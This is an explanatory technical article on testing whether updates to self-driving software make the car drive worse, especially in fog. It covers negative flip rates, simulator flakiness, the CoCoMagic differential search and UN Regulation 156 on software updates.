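NHTSA closed the Summon case on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor. Its closing record includes no comparison of crash rates before and after the updates, and no count of how often the new checks stop a car whose cameras are clear. A fair test would run the old and new versions on the same images, taken through lenses with measured amounts of snow and condensation and through clean lenses as a control.

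## Comparing an old and a new version on the same tests

Running the old and new versions of Summon's software on the same images would show which cases each update fixed and which it broke. Engineers can compare whole driving systems the same way.

### Why retraining moves errors around

In ordinary code, a programmer who changes one function can list the other functions that use it and rerun only their tests. This isn't possible with a neural network, because most of its millions of numbers, called weights, affect every output. Retraining a network to recognise electric scooters changes most of the weights, so it can also change how the network responds to a pushchair in the rain.

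Training reduces a network's average error, and many different sets of weights give about the same average. The set that training produces depends partly on random choices, and ordinary training does not reward a network for being right on the same images as its predecessor. In driving, for example, the twelve copies of CILRS crashed in different ways, although they differed only in their random choices.

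Changes also spread from one module to the next. In *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 122 studies, Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025) point out that traditional regression testing assumes the effects of a change stay local, but a small change in an autonomous system can affect perception, planning and control. Suppose new perception software draws the boxes around parked cars 15 centimetres wider because that matches the labels better. On a narrow street, the planner may now calculate that the gap is too small and stop the car, even though the planning code has not changed.

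### The negative flip rate

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a measure of this problem for image classifiers:

negative flip rate = tests the old version passes and the new one fails / all tests

Two copies of ResNet-152, an image network, were trained on the same photographs from different random starts. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one copy with the other would leave accuracy unchanged but give a negative flip rate (the share of images the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong) of 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 gave a rate of 3%.

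These networks are old, but later work has found the same effect in newer models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flips in updates of language models, and more of them when the update brought only a small gain. That is worrying for driving software, which often changes in small steps. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that adding new categories pushes the existing ones closer together, so a slight shift in the boundary between two categories can turn a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

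To reduce negative flips, Yan and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the new network. For each training example, the penalty is

λ × (α + β × *c*) × *D*

Here *D* measures how far the new network's output is from the old network's, and *c* is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The other three values are settings. A β above zero penalizes the new network more for departing from the old one's correct answers than from its mistakes.

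In a test with two copies of a smaller network, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights, which would make it hard to run in a car. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the old network and chooses between its output and the new network's case by case. A car would then need enough computing power to run both.

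A low flip rate alone does not justify an update, since an exact copy of the old network would have a flip rate of zero. The penalty applies only to the training examples, so if few of them show fog, it does little to preserve the old network's performance in fog.

### Failures that appear only under perturbation

After an update, a system may still detect a cyclist in clear air but miss the same cyclist in fog, where the old version detected them. Comparing the two versions only on clear images would not reveal this loss. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call such cases robustness negative flips.

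Angioni and colleagues studied adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker calculates to cause a mistake. Each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They counted a flip when the attack found a change that fooled the new model but none that fooled the old one. They ranked seven image classifiers by robustness and found that replacing a classifier with a more robust one still caused some flips. The new model also failed on the unaltered image in very few of these cases, so ordinary tests would have missed nearly all the flips.

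These results do not show how common such flips are in bad weather, because fog is not designed to target a network's weakest point. But the method is easy to apply to fog. Engineers can run each scenario in clear air and at five fog levels, and record the highest level that each version passes. If the old version passes up to level 4 and the new one only up to level 1, the update has made the system less robust to fog in that scenario, even though both versions pass in clear air.

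### A worked comparison

Suppose engineers run two versions on the same 10,000 scenarios, 200 of them in fog. The old version passes 9,700 and the new one passes 9,780. The invented figures below show how the results changed. A positive flip is a scenario that the old version fails and the new one passes.

| | All scenarios | Fog only |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 10,000 | 200 |
| Negative flips | 150 (1.5%) | 16 (8%) |
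| Positive flips | 230 (2.3%) | 4 (2%) |
| Change in passes | +80 | −12 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.00005 | 0.012 |

The new version fails 220 scenarios, including 150 that the old version passed. More than two thirds of its failures are therefore new, which the rise in the pass rate from 97% to 97.8% does not show.

The p-values come from McNemar's test, a paired test that excludes scenarios in which both versions got the same result, because these don't favour either version. If the two versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to be negative as positive, like a coin toss. In fog there were 20 flips. The chance of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses is 0.59%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 1.2%.

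Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive. If the engineers had treated the two overall pass rates as coming from separate sets of 10,000 scenarios, the p-value would have been about 0.0004, eight times as large.

A p-value of 0.012 would be fairly strong evidence if fog were the only condition tested. But suppose the engineers also checked rain, snow, glare, darkness and 15 other conditions, and fog gave the worst result. If the update had changed nothing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent conditions would give a p-value this low is about

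1 − (1 − 0.012)^20 = 21%

A common correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of checks, which gives 0.0025. The p-value for the fog result is well above that limit. Even 17 negative flips out of 20 would give a p-value of 0.0026, which is still slightly too high.

The new version may still be worse in fog. The best estimate is a loss of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points before any correction for the 20 checks. The engineers could run both versions on several hundred new fog scenarios. The correction would not apply to that test, because they would be testing a single condition chosen in advance. They could also name fog as a priority before the first comparison, since they already know it is dangerous.

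Sixteen failures are also few enough to examine one by one. The flip rate counts a late stop and a fatal collision equally, so a single serious failure could justify holding back the update. Examining the failures would also show whether they are independent. If 12 of the 16 came from slight variations of one junction, the p-value would overstate the evidence of a general problem in fog, but the engineers would have found a specific fault to fix.

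### Choosing which recorded drives to replay

After an update, engineers often replay recorded drives and compare the new version's output with the old version's. If the old version classed a traffic light as red and the new one classes it as green, at least one is wrong. The comparison alone doesn't show which, so someone has to check a label or the picture.

Replaying everything is slow and often repetitive, since ten minutes on an empty motorway may contain only one situation. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems*, present a method called STRaP that shortens recordings in several steps:

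1. It converts each moment into a list of codes for the objects present and their properties, such as a pedestrian crossing or a round red traffic light.
2. It joins consecutive moments with the same codes into a segment, after smoothing out brief glitches.
3. It keeps about the first three seconds of each segment and deletes segments whose codes have already occurred.
4. It puts segments with many or rare features first, because unusual scenes are more likely to reveal faults.

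Deng and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They inserted artificial faults into its code, for example by changing a constant. The shortened recordings took 34% to 77% less time to replay and revealed 98.8% of the faults that the full recordings did. The lowest rate was 92.3%, for traffic-light detection on one map. On average, the first fault appeared after one or two segments.

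The test was small, with three simulated recordings of 73 to 96 seconds each. The inserted faults may also be easier to find than the side effects of retraining. A wrong constant can affect every scene of a certain kind, while a retrained network might miss only pedestrians in dark coats.

A more basic weakness for weather testing is that the method's codes describe objects but not visibility. If the software detects the same car and traffic light on a clear day and in fog, the two segments get the same codes and the method deletes the second. Engineers looking for regressions in bad weather would need to add codes for fog, rain and light. Keeping only the first three seconds could also remove the part of a drive when fog gradually thickens.

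Any such method can choose only from recorded situations. CoCoMagic instead searches for new scenarios in which two versions behave differently. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that it could support regression testing.

### Simulators that give different verdicts on the same run

In closed-loop simulation, a test that passes on one version and fails on the other is evidence about the update only if rerunning the same version would give the same result, and simulators do not guarantee that.

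In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes ten times in CARLA with the same driving system. On 96 routes (43.6%), the count of at least one type of safety violation differed between runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two simulators used different driving systems and scenarios, so the gap does not come from the simulators alone.

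The violations that varied most in CARLA were collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly for the traffic. The counts of red-light and stop-sign violations hardly varied. In one scenario, a car from the next lane cut in ahead of the tested car in some runs, while in others it hit the tested car more gently from further back.

In 217 of the 220 routes, two runs had already diverged by the third set of sensor data, which points to the way the simulator sets up a scenario. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several underlying causes:

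- Programs running in parallel may finish in a different order each time.
- Rounding errors depend on the order of calculations.
- Some parts of a simulator may use the computer's clock instead of simulated time.

They also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. That figure exaggerates the difference, because their measure multiplies the similarities of all steps so far. At 20 steps a second, with two comparisons per step, an average similarity of 99.5% per comparison brings the product below 10% within 12 seconds. The changed violation counts are better evidence of a practical problem.

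*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports that, across five combinations of simulator and driving system, between 1% and 74% of tests switched between pass and fail when repeated. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle in the first run and hit it in the second, and both runs looked realistic.

Such changes create false flips. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 scenarios in the worked example pass half the time with either version. Running the old version twice would then produce about 50 negative and 50 positive flips. The paired test would still be fair, because false flips are equally likely in either direction, but a real loss would be harder to detect. Engineers can measure this noise by comparing the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one.

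It is fairer to run both versions ten times on each doubtful scenario and compare the number of passes than to rerun only the new version's failures. Rerunning those failures and forgiving any that pass the second time would give the new version two chances and the old one only one. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to identify unreliable tests from a single run, which could limit the reruns to tests that need them. The classifiers scored 82% to 96% on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 100% is the best possible score.

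Some researchers drop tests that give inconsistent results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. This keeps the data clean but may remove the most important cases, since a car that narrowly misses a bicycle in one run is the most likely to hit it in the next. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead looks for failures on which several simulators agree. These failures are less likely to come from a quirk of one simulator, though the method may favour obvious failures over borderline ones.

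### Replaying the planner alone

Engineers can avoid much of this randomness by testing only part of the system. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planning module always produces the same path from the same input. In a full simulation, that input varies because messages from the other modules arrive at slightly different times.

The DeFT method records the messages sent during a simulated drive. For each path the planner produced, it works out which messages the planner had probably used, feeds them to the planner again and checks whether the same path comes out. It exactly reproduced 97% of about 231,000 planned paths, compared with fewer than 1% when the full simulation was rerun.

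Huai and colleagues began with 6,158 simulated scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision. They reran each one nine times.

| | Full simulation | Planner alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reproduced in a single rerun | 86% to 91% | 100% |
| Failures reproduced in all nine reruns | 471 of 658 (72%) | 658 of 658 |

The planner tests also reproduced failures in 44% to 78% less time. In a smaller check on Autoware, another open-source system, the replayed paths were again nearly identical to the originals.

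The two columns measure slightly different things. The full simulation reproduces a collision, while the planner test reproduces the planned path that led to one. If an updated planner no longer produces that path, Huai and colleagues take this as a sign that it avoids the collision. However, the new path could run into something else, and the open-loop test does not show what would happen next. An engineer would need to check that the new path is safe and then run the scenario in the full simulation.

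DeFT is therefore most useful for confirming that a planner update has fixed a known failure or has not changed good decisions. It cannot detect a regression in perception if the planner receives messages from the old perception software. An end-to-end model may also have no separate planner for DeFT to test.

### When the test software changes

The test software can also change between two versions. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. Driving companies can use them for simulation and planning.

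The researchers used 506 tests, each with one video of a physically possible event and one of an impossible event, such as an object passing through a solid barrier. The model had to identify the possible one. They ran each test four times, with the model using a different length of video each time, and took the majority verdict. A two-two split counted as undecided.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 model stayed the same, and only the program that scored it changed. The first revision fixed a fault that had added meaningless zeros to an average. The second changed how much of each video went into the calculation.

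| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on decided tests | 48.3% to 48.5% | 48.5% to 51.1% |
| Tests with a correct majority | 227 to 228 | 228 to 226 |
| Tests whose result changed | 11 | 214 |
| Tests that got worse | 5 | 114 |

After the second revision, the model got fewer tests right, but its accuracy rose because the number of decided tests fell from 470 to 442. A company could report such a rise as an improvement without noticing that more tests had ended undecided.

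Counting negative flips in the majority verdict would also have missed 43 of the 114 tests that got worse. In 35 of those 43, the model went from four correct verdicts to three, so the majority was still correct. Driving tests could also compare the number of passes as well as the overall verdict. A car that used to stop for a pedestrian from all four starting positions and now stops from only three has lost some safety margin, even if the overall verdict is still a pass.

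These numbers are weak evidence about driving. The videos show simple physics, and V-JEPA 2 scored roughly what a model would get by guessing, about 50%. Results near that level may change more easily than those of a driving system that passes 97% of its tests. Rerunning the old version whenever the test software changes is still better than comparing new results with stored ones.

### Running new software without letting it steer

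After tests on recordings and in simulation, a company can run the new version in cars on the road while the old version keeps control. Engineers call this shadow mode. The new version receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do. The car records moments when the two versions' decisions differ, for example when the new one would have braked and the old one did not.

In shadow mode, the new version runs in the car while the old version drives, which exposes the new software to real fog and traffic at little risk. The test is still open-loop, so the new version's steering errors never build up. Recording only disagreements also misses mistakes that both versions make. Running two versions at once puts extra load on the car's computer, which can hide or create delays.

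The next step is a staged release, in which the company lets the new version drive a small share of its cars, perhaps 1%, and extends the release if nothing goes wrong. If it chooses those cars at random and compares them with the rest over the same weeks, differences in drivers, weather and publicity largely cancel out.

Releasing an update to a few cars first is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. Suppose a company updates 40 of its 4,000 cars, and each car drives 150 miles a day. The updated cars drive 6,000 miles a day in total. If the old version brakes for no reason once every 1,000 miles and the new one does so twice as often, the updated cars will have about 84 false brakings in a week instead of 42, which is hard to miss. But if the new version causes a serious crash once every million miles, the updated cars will have one about every five and a half months, and the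 company will probably have extended the release long before then.

### Why rare weather takes so long to check

A simple formula shows how much a record without failures can prove. If a car fails with probability *p* in each mile, independently of other miles, the chance of no failures in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest value of *p* that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

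(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show with 95% confidence that serious crashes happen less than once per million miles, a fleet has to drive about three million miles without one. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If there is one crash, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million miles.

With all 4,000 cars on the new version, the fleet drives 600,000 miles a day and covers three million miles in five days. But if only 0.5% of those miles are in fog, it drives 3,000 fog miles a day and needs 1,000 days to reach three million and make the same claim about fog. During the 1% release, the cars on the new version drive 30 fog miles a day and would need about 270 years.

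The company will have replaced the software long before that. If it releases a new version every two months, each one drives about 180,000 miles in fog. If a version has no crashes in those miles, the company can conclude only that its crash rate in fog is below one per 60,000 miles, a limit far too loose to rule out a dangerous regression.

In practice the problem is worse, because the miles are not independent. A hundred cars that cross the same fog bank on the same morning meet similar conditions, so their miles provide less evidence than the same distance spread over many roads and days.

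The rule also applies to replayed scenarios, which are easier to run in large numbers. If the new version has no negative flips in 3,000 varied fog scenarios, its negative flip rate in such scenarios is below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The company could then use some of the older version's road record as evidence for the new one, but only to the extent that the replayed fog resembles the fog on the road.

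## Searching for situations in which the new version drives worse

Stored tests cannot reveal that an update makes the car drive worse in a situation they don't include, such as when a pedestrian is on a crossing in the rain. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, which generates new situations in a simulator and searches for those in which two versions behave most differently. Yousefizadeh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in May 2026. Of the eight search-based methods in the review by Song and colleagues, CoCoMagic is the only one designed to find scenes where two versions behave differently. The other seven look for scenes that are dangerous for a single version.

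### Tests without a known correct answer

A newly generated traffic scene has no correct answer to check the car's driving against, unlike a recorded image that someone has labelled by hand. For most scenes, nobody could write one. A car approaching a narrow gap beside a parked lorry might wait, pass at 15 km/h or pass at 20 km/h, and all three could be safe. Software testers call any reliable source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

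A metamorphic relation avoids the problem by comparing two related scenes. It is a rule for how the output should change when the tester changes the input in a particular way. For example, if rain starts and nothing else changes, the car should slow down, and the tester can check this without knowing the right speed in either scene.

Differential testing compares two versions' outputs on the same input, as engineers do with replayed drives. It does not require knowing the correct output either, but it cannot show which version is right.

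In one of CoCoMagic's tests, the car in the original scene crosses a junction in clear weather with nobody in its way. CoCoMagic then puts a pedestrian on the crossing ahead and changes the weather to rain. With the old version of the software, the car slows and stops at a safe distance, but with the new version it keeps its speed and passes close to the pedestrian.

Identifying a regression requires both differential testing and the relation. Differential testing alone would have flagged this scene, but also many harmless ones in which one version brakes a little earlier than the other. Checking only the relation would have shown that the new version failed to slow down, but not whether the old version had the same fault.

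### Scoring the difference between two versions

CoCoMagic measures how badly each version breaks a relation and uses the difference as its score, called fitness. For a relation that expects the car to slow down, a simplified version of the calculation is

violation = speed after the change − (speed before the change − required reduction), or 0 if this is negative

fitness = | violation by the new version − violation by the old version |

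The invented speeds below are in metres per second, and the relation requires a reduction of at least 2.

| Case | Old version | New version | Old violation | New violation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 8 → 3 | 8 → 7.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Improvement | 8 → 7.5 | 8 → 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fault in both versions | 8 → 7.5 | 8 → 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| New version always faster | 8 → 5 | 12 → 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
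| New version always slower | 8 → 5 | 4 → 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The search scores improvements as highly as regressions, so engineers have to separate them afterwards by checking which version broke the relation. A graded score also detects a partial loss of caution that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Jiang and colleagues consider this essential for automated driving, where very small errors can have severe consequences.

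The last two rows show a weakness in the fitness measure. A new version that passes the pedestrian at 9 metres per second instead of 5 gets a fitness of zero because it slowed down enough. A new version that was already driving slowly gets the same fitness as a real regression, although it passes the pedestrian more slowly than the old version. Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that breaking a relation confirms a safety-relevant problem, which is too strong here. Comparing the two versions' actual speeds and distances from the pedestrian would catch both errors.

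### Evolving scenes and changes separately

A scene includes the car's route, the weather, the brightness and the position and speed of every other road user, so there are far too many combinations to try. CoCoMagic uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly selects the best candidates, combines them and alters them at random. It keeps one population of scenes and another of changes to scenes, such as "add a pedestrian ahead and make it rain". A change that exposes a fault at one junction may also do so at others, and keeping changes separate from scenes lets the method test this.

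Each round has five steps:

1. The program pairs every scene with a few changes from an archive, and every change with a few archived scenes.
2. It runs both software versions on each new pair and calculates the fitness.
3. It gives each scene and each change the highest fitness that any of its pairs achieved. A change that is harmless at nine junctions but exposes a dangerous fault at the tenth is worth keeping.
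4. It archives the best candidates together with others that differ from them, and marks down near copies so that one successful scene does not take over.
5. It creates new candidates by swapping weather or objects between two parents and making random adjustments. The car's route stays the same.

Left to itself, such a search can drift towards scenes that no car will ever meet. CoCoMagic therefore compares each test with the most similar scene from earlier drives. If the distance between them exceeds a limit θ, the program reduces the fitness:

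adjusted fitness = fitness / e^(c × (distance − θ))

The distance combines differences in weather, light and the objects present, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. Yousefizadeh and colleagues set *c* to 6.66, which reduces a fitness of 1.5 to 0.77 if the test is 0.1 over the limit and to 0.20 if it is 0.3 over. A strange scene can therefore remain in the search only if it reveals a very large difference between the two versions.

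### Two versions of Interfuser

The experiment compared the original version of Interfuser with a retrained one. Interfuser is an end-to-end model that combines camera images with lidar data, and it once ranked among the best systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. The realism check used about 800 scenes from Interfuser's own drives in the simulator, so "realistic" here means similar to earlier simulated driving.

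The researchers took eleven relations from earlier studies. Five expect the car to slow down:

- when a pedestrian appears at the roadside
- when a pedestrian appears ahead
- when a vehicle appears ahead
- when day changes to night
- when sunshine changes to rain

Under the other six relations, the steering should stay about the same while the car avoids an obstacle, for example when the obstacle changes size or speed or when more road users appear. No relation covers fog or glare. CoCoMagic searched the two groups separately because changes in speed and steering are measured on different scales.

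Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared the method with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves each scene and its change as a single unit. They ran each method ten times, with 500 simulations per run. The table gives the results for the slowing relations.

| | CoCoMagic | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the differences found | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
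| Highest fitness, approximately | 3.80 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| Average hours per run | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

A run takes seven and a half hours, so a company could search each candidate release overnight before deciding whether to send it out.

The researchers also counted distinct differences, meaning those that were severe enough and sufficiently unlike one another. Over the course of a run, CoCoMagic's count averaged 126% higher than the genetic algorithm's and 169% higher than random search's. In the first version of the paper, the leads were 184% and 54%. The two analyses used slightly different thresholds, but the size of the advantage is clearly uncertain. The genetic algorithm also found more differences when the researchers accepted milder ones but required them to be very different from one another.

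All three methods found few differences in absolute terms. In the first version of the paper, with 200 simulations and moderate thresholds, CoCoMagic found an average of 2.2 distinct differences per run, compared with 1.0 for the genetic algorithm and 0.9 for random search.

### Rerunning the alarms

Simulator results vary between runs, so a search that keeps the largest differences will also keep some that were large by chance. CoCoMagic therefore repeated every test with a difference above 0.2 three times and took the median.

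| Relations | Tests evaluated | Differences above 0.2 at first | Still above 0.2 after reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 1,068 | 337 | 296 |
| Steady steering | 1,555 | 75 | 63 |

About 13% of the alarms disappeared on rerun. CoCoMagic repeats only the tests that raised an alarm, so the reruns cannot reveal a regression that did not show up the first time.

After the reruns, 28% of the tests of slowing down showed a difference, compared with 4% of the steering tests. These percentages do not estimate how often the two versions would differ on the road, because the search looks for such cases and generates variations of those it finds. Many of the 296 cases may come from the same fault. Estimating a rate requires a fixed, representative set of tests, as in a count of negative flips.

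### The cost of realistic scenes

CoCoMagic normally starts with random scenes and uses the penalty to keep the search realistic. Yousefizadeh and colleagues also tried removing the penalty and starting from scenes that Interfuser had encountered in earlier drives.

| Variant | Average distance from earlier drives | Distinct differences found | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no penalty | 2.94 | baseline | 1.41 |
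| Random start, penalty | 2.73 | 4% fewer | 1.35 |
| Start from earlier drives, no penalty | 1.89 | 21% fewer | 1.20 |
| Start from earlier drives, penalty | 1.55 | 34% fewer | 0.91 |

The average fitness of the normal method is 1.35 here instead of 1.55 because this comparison includes smaller differences.

The penalty alone made the tests only 7% closer to earlier drives. CoCoMagic's main results therefore come from scenes almost as unusual as those from an unrestricted search. Starting the search from earlier drives had a much larger effect, but combining this with the penalty reduced average fitness by about a third compared with the unrestricted search.

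A company deciding whether to release an update this week might prefer the realistic variant, because it finds situations the company's cars are more likely to meet. The unrestricted variant is better for finding rare and severe faults. Both variants depend on the stored drives. If these contain no night driving, a search that stays close to them will rarely test the car at night, even though the update may have made its night driving worse.

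### Turning hundreds of tests into a few rules

To help engineers understand what went wrong in the 296 scenes, CoCoMagic uses a program called RuleFit to look for conditions that the scenes have in common. RuleFit builds many small decision trees, turns their branches into if-then rules and keeps the few that best predict the difference between the versions. The researchers trained it on 2,573 tests from all their search methods, including 606 in which the versions did not differ, and limited it to 30 rules.

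According to one rule, the new version tends to do worse when the car is moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left is extremely close. A second rule links worse behaviour to a fixed obstacle very close ahead, and a third links better behaviour to driving slowly in very dark conditions. An engineer could use these rules to check whether the retraining data lacks examples of nearby pedestrians.

The rules predict the size of a difference only roughly. Their average error was 0.71, while CoCoMagic's average difference was 1.55. Two less readable methods, with a thousand or more rules each, were only slightly more accurate, with average errors of 0.68 and 0.67. Every test with a difference matched at least one rule, but that is easy to achieve with almost 30 rules of about two conditions each.

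Four people who work on automated driving rated ten of the rules. On average, they gave the rules 4.0 out of 5 for being easy to understand and 3.8 for helping to decide what to test next. The study did not check whether the rules helped anyone find the cause of a fault.

A rule may also reflect how the search ran rather than how the software drives. If the search happened to generate many scenes with a pedestrian on the left, a rule could include that detail even though a pedestrian on the right causes the same failure. Engineers could check this by generating pairs of scenes that differ only in which side the pedestrian is on, then running both versions of the software on them. Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe the rules as starting points for an investigation, not as diagnoses.

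### Are the relations right, and do the differences matter?

People choose the relations, and a poor choice produces false regressions. One of the steering relations requires the car to steer the same way around an obstacle after it is made larger. A wider obstacle may require more steering, so a version that breaks this relation could be the safer one. The researchers calibrated the relations in a pilot study and allow some tolerance, which reduces the problem without removing it.

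The relations on light and weather are also debatable. A car travelling at 20 km/h on a well-lit street may have no reason to slow down at nightfall. A better relation would require the car to be able to stop within the distance it can see. That would also work for fog, if the simulator's fog affects the cameras and lidar realistically.

Faults that no relation covers can go undetected. None of the eleven relations covers red lights, so an update that made the car run them in the rain could be missed unless it also changed the car's speed or steering in a way that broke another relation. Engineers can add relations, but each needs a number that the program can measure. "Keep at least two metres from the pedestrian" would work, but "drive more cautiously" is too vague.

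The experiment also covers only one driving model, one retrained version and one simulator. A modular system might fail in other ways, and a small update might produce far fewer differences than this retraining did. Running the same search on two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting points would show how many differences appear without an update. If the search found 250 between those copies, finding 296 after an update would be little evidence of the update's effect. Without that comparison, a company cannot use the number of differences to decide whether to release a new version. It has to judge the individual scenes, as Yousefizadeh and colleagues recommend.

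### Searching with images, and keeping the failures

*Regression Fuzzing for Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRFuzz, an earlier method that searches for regressions in image classifiers. DRFuzz alters labelled images step by step to find new negative flips, which are versions that the old network classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. A separate network rejects altered images that no longer look natural, which serves the same purpose as CoCoMagic's realism penalty.

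DRFuzz's task is simpler because a slightly blurred picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. The original label is therefore still correct, and the method needs no metamorphic relation about speed or steering. Classifying an image is also much faster than simulating a drive, so the search can try far more candidates. However, DRFuzz cannot show whether a wrong classification would change what the car does. A company with a modular system could use a search like DRFuzz on its perception software and CoCoMagic on the whole car.

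Once a search has found a regression, engineers need to make sure it does not come back. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to turn one known failure into a family of related tests. The method identifies the pattern that caused the failure, varies the rest of the scene and checks that each new failure has the same cause. Engineers rerun the whole family after an update. For the rainy crossing, the tests could vary the pedestrian's position, the strength of the rain and the car's speed. A new version that stopped only in the original scene would fail many of these tests, showing that the retraining had fixed one example without removing the underlying fault.

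## Legal control of software updates

A company that finds a regression like the one at the rainy crossing can often decide for itself whether to release the update. The law limits that freedom most in Europe, where an authority must approve a car model before anyone can sell it. This type approval covers the car with particular software, so after every update someone must judge whether the approval still holds. UN Regulation 156 sets out how manufacturers must make that judgement.

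### The update system and the identification number

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) entered into force on 22 January 2021. It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says its aim is to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with the type approval and continues to do so.

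Each manufacturer must run a software update management system, a documented set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis, explains that the authority assesses the vehicle separately. The audit covers procedures, so a manufacturer with excellent records could still release software that drives badly in fog.

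An identification number called the RXSWIN links the software to its approval. For steering software under UN Regulation 79, for example, the number begins with "RX79" and the rest identifies the manufacturer's software version, according to UL Solutions, a testing company. An inspector can read the number from the car, and the manufacturer must keep a register of all the software the number covers.

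UL Solutions recommends a different number for each software version, but the regulation requires a new one only if a change leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number can therefore run differently trained networks, and an inspector would need the manufacturer's records to find out.

### A fog update, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer retrains the perception network in its driver-assistance system. The car will now warn the driver and slow down when visibility falls below 150 metres, instead of 100. Under Regulation 156, the update goes through these steps:

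1. The manufacturer records the old and new software versions, the hardware they run on and the data needed to prove that nobody has altered the files.
2. Engineers trace which other systems depend on the network. If emergency braking uses it too, they have to consider both.
3. They list the cars that will receive the update and confirm that it suits each configuration. Cars with an older camera may need a different version.
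4. They judge whether the update affects the approval. This includes asking whether entries in the approval file need to change, whether the earlier test results still cover the car and whether any changed function affects the approval.
5. If it does, the manufacturer goes to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for new tests. An extension means a new RXSWIN.
6. The manufacturer records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the software passed its checks.
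7. Before installation, the owner learns what the update is for, how it changes the car's functions, how long it will take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterwards, the owner learns whether it succeeded.

Step 4 is easy in this example because the approval file gives a threshold of 100 metres and the new threshold is 150. If the manufacturer instead retrained the network on more fog images and left the threshold alone, no description in the file would change, and an engineer could conclude in good faith that the approval was unaffected. But the network might have become worse at detecting cyclists in fog, and the authority might not learn of the change until it audited the records or investigated a crash.

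The regulation also requires the car to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails to install. This requirement does not protect against an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

The UN has been revising Regulation 156. Manufacturers may have to change their management systems to meet the amended version, according to a September 2025 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

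### Weather in the UN rules on driving systems

Regulation 156 covers updates to any kind of vehicle software. Separate regulations set requirements for the driving itself. Three of the four texts below are in force in December 2026.

| Regulation | Covers | Status | Weather limits | Reports from the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | Software updates | In force since January 2021 | None | None on driving performance |
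| 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | In force since January 2021 | System must respond when conditions shorten its detection range | Critical incidents |
| 171 | Driver control assistance (Level 2) | In force since September 2024 | Manufacturer describes the limits, and the system alerts the driver when it detects that it has passed them | Safety-critical events and a regular report |
| Draft 185 | Automated driving systems in general | Not in force | Manufacturer defines the operational design domain and shows that the system is safe in it | Monitoring and reporting after release |

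Regulation 157 is the most specific about poor visibility. A system limited to 60 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in less than three seconds at that speed. If fog shortens that range, the system may slow down, hand control back to the driver or refuse to switch on. The manufacturer describes its strategy for these conditions, and the authority assesses it. Approval under Regulation 171 involves track tests, drives on public roads and a review of the manufacturer's documents.

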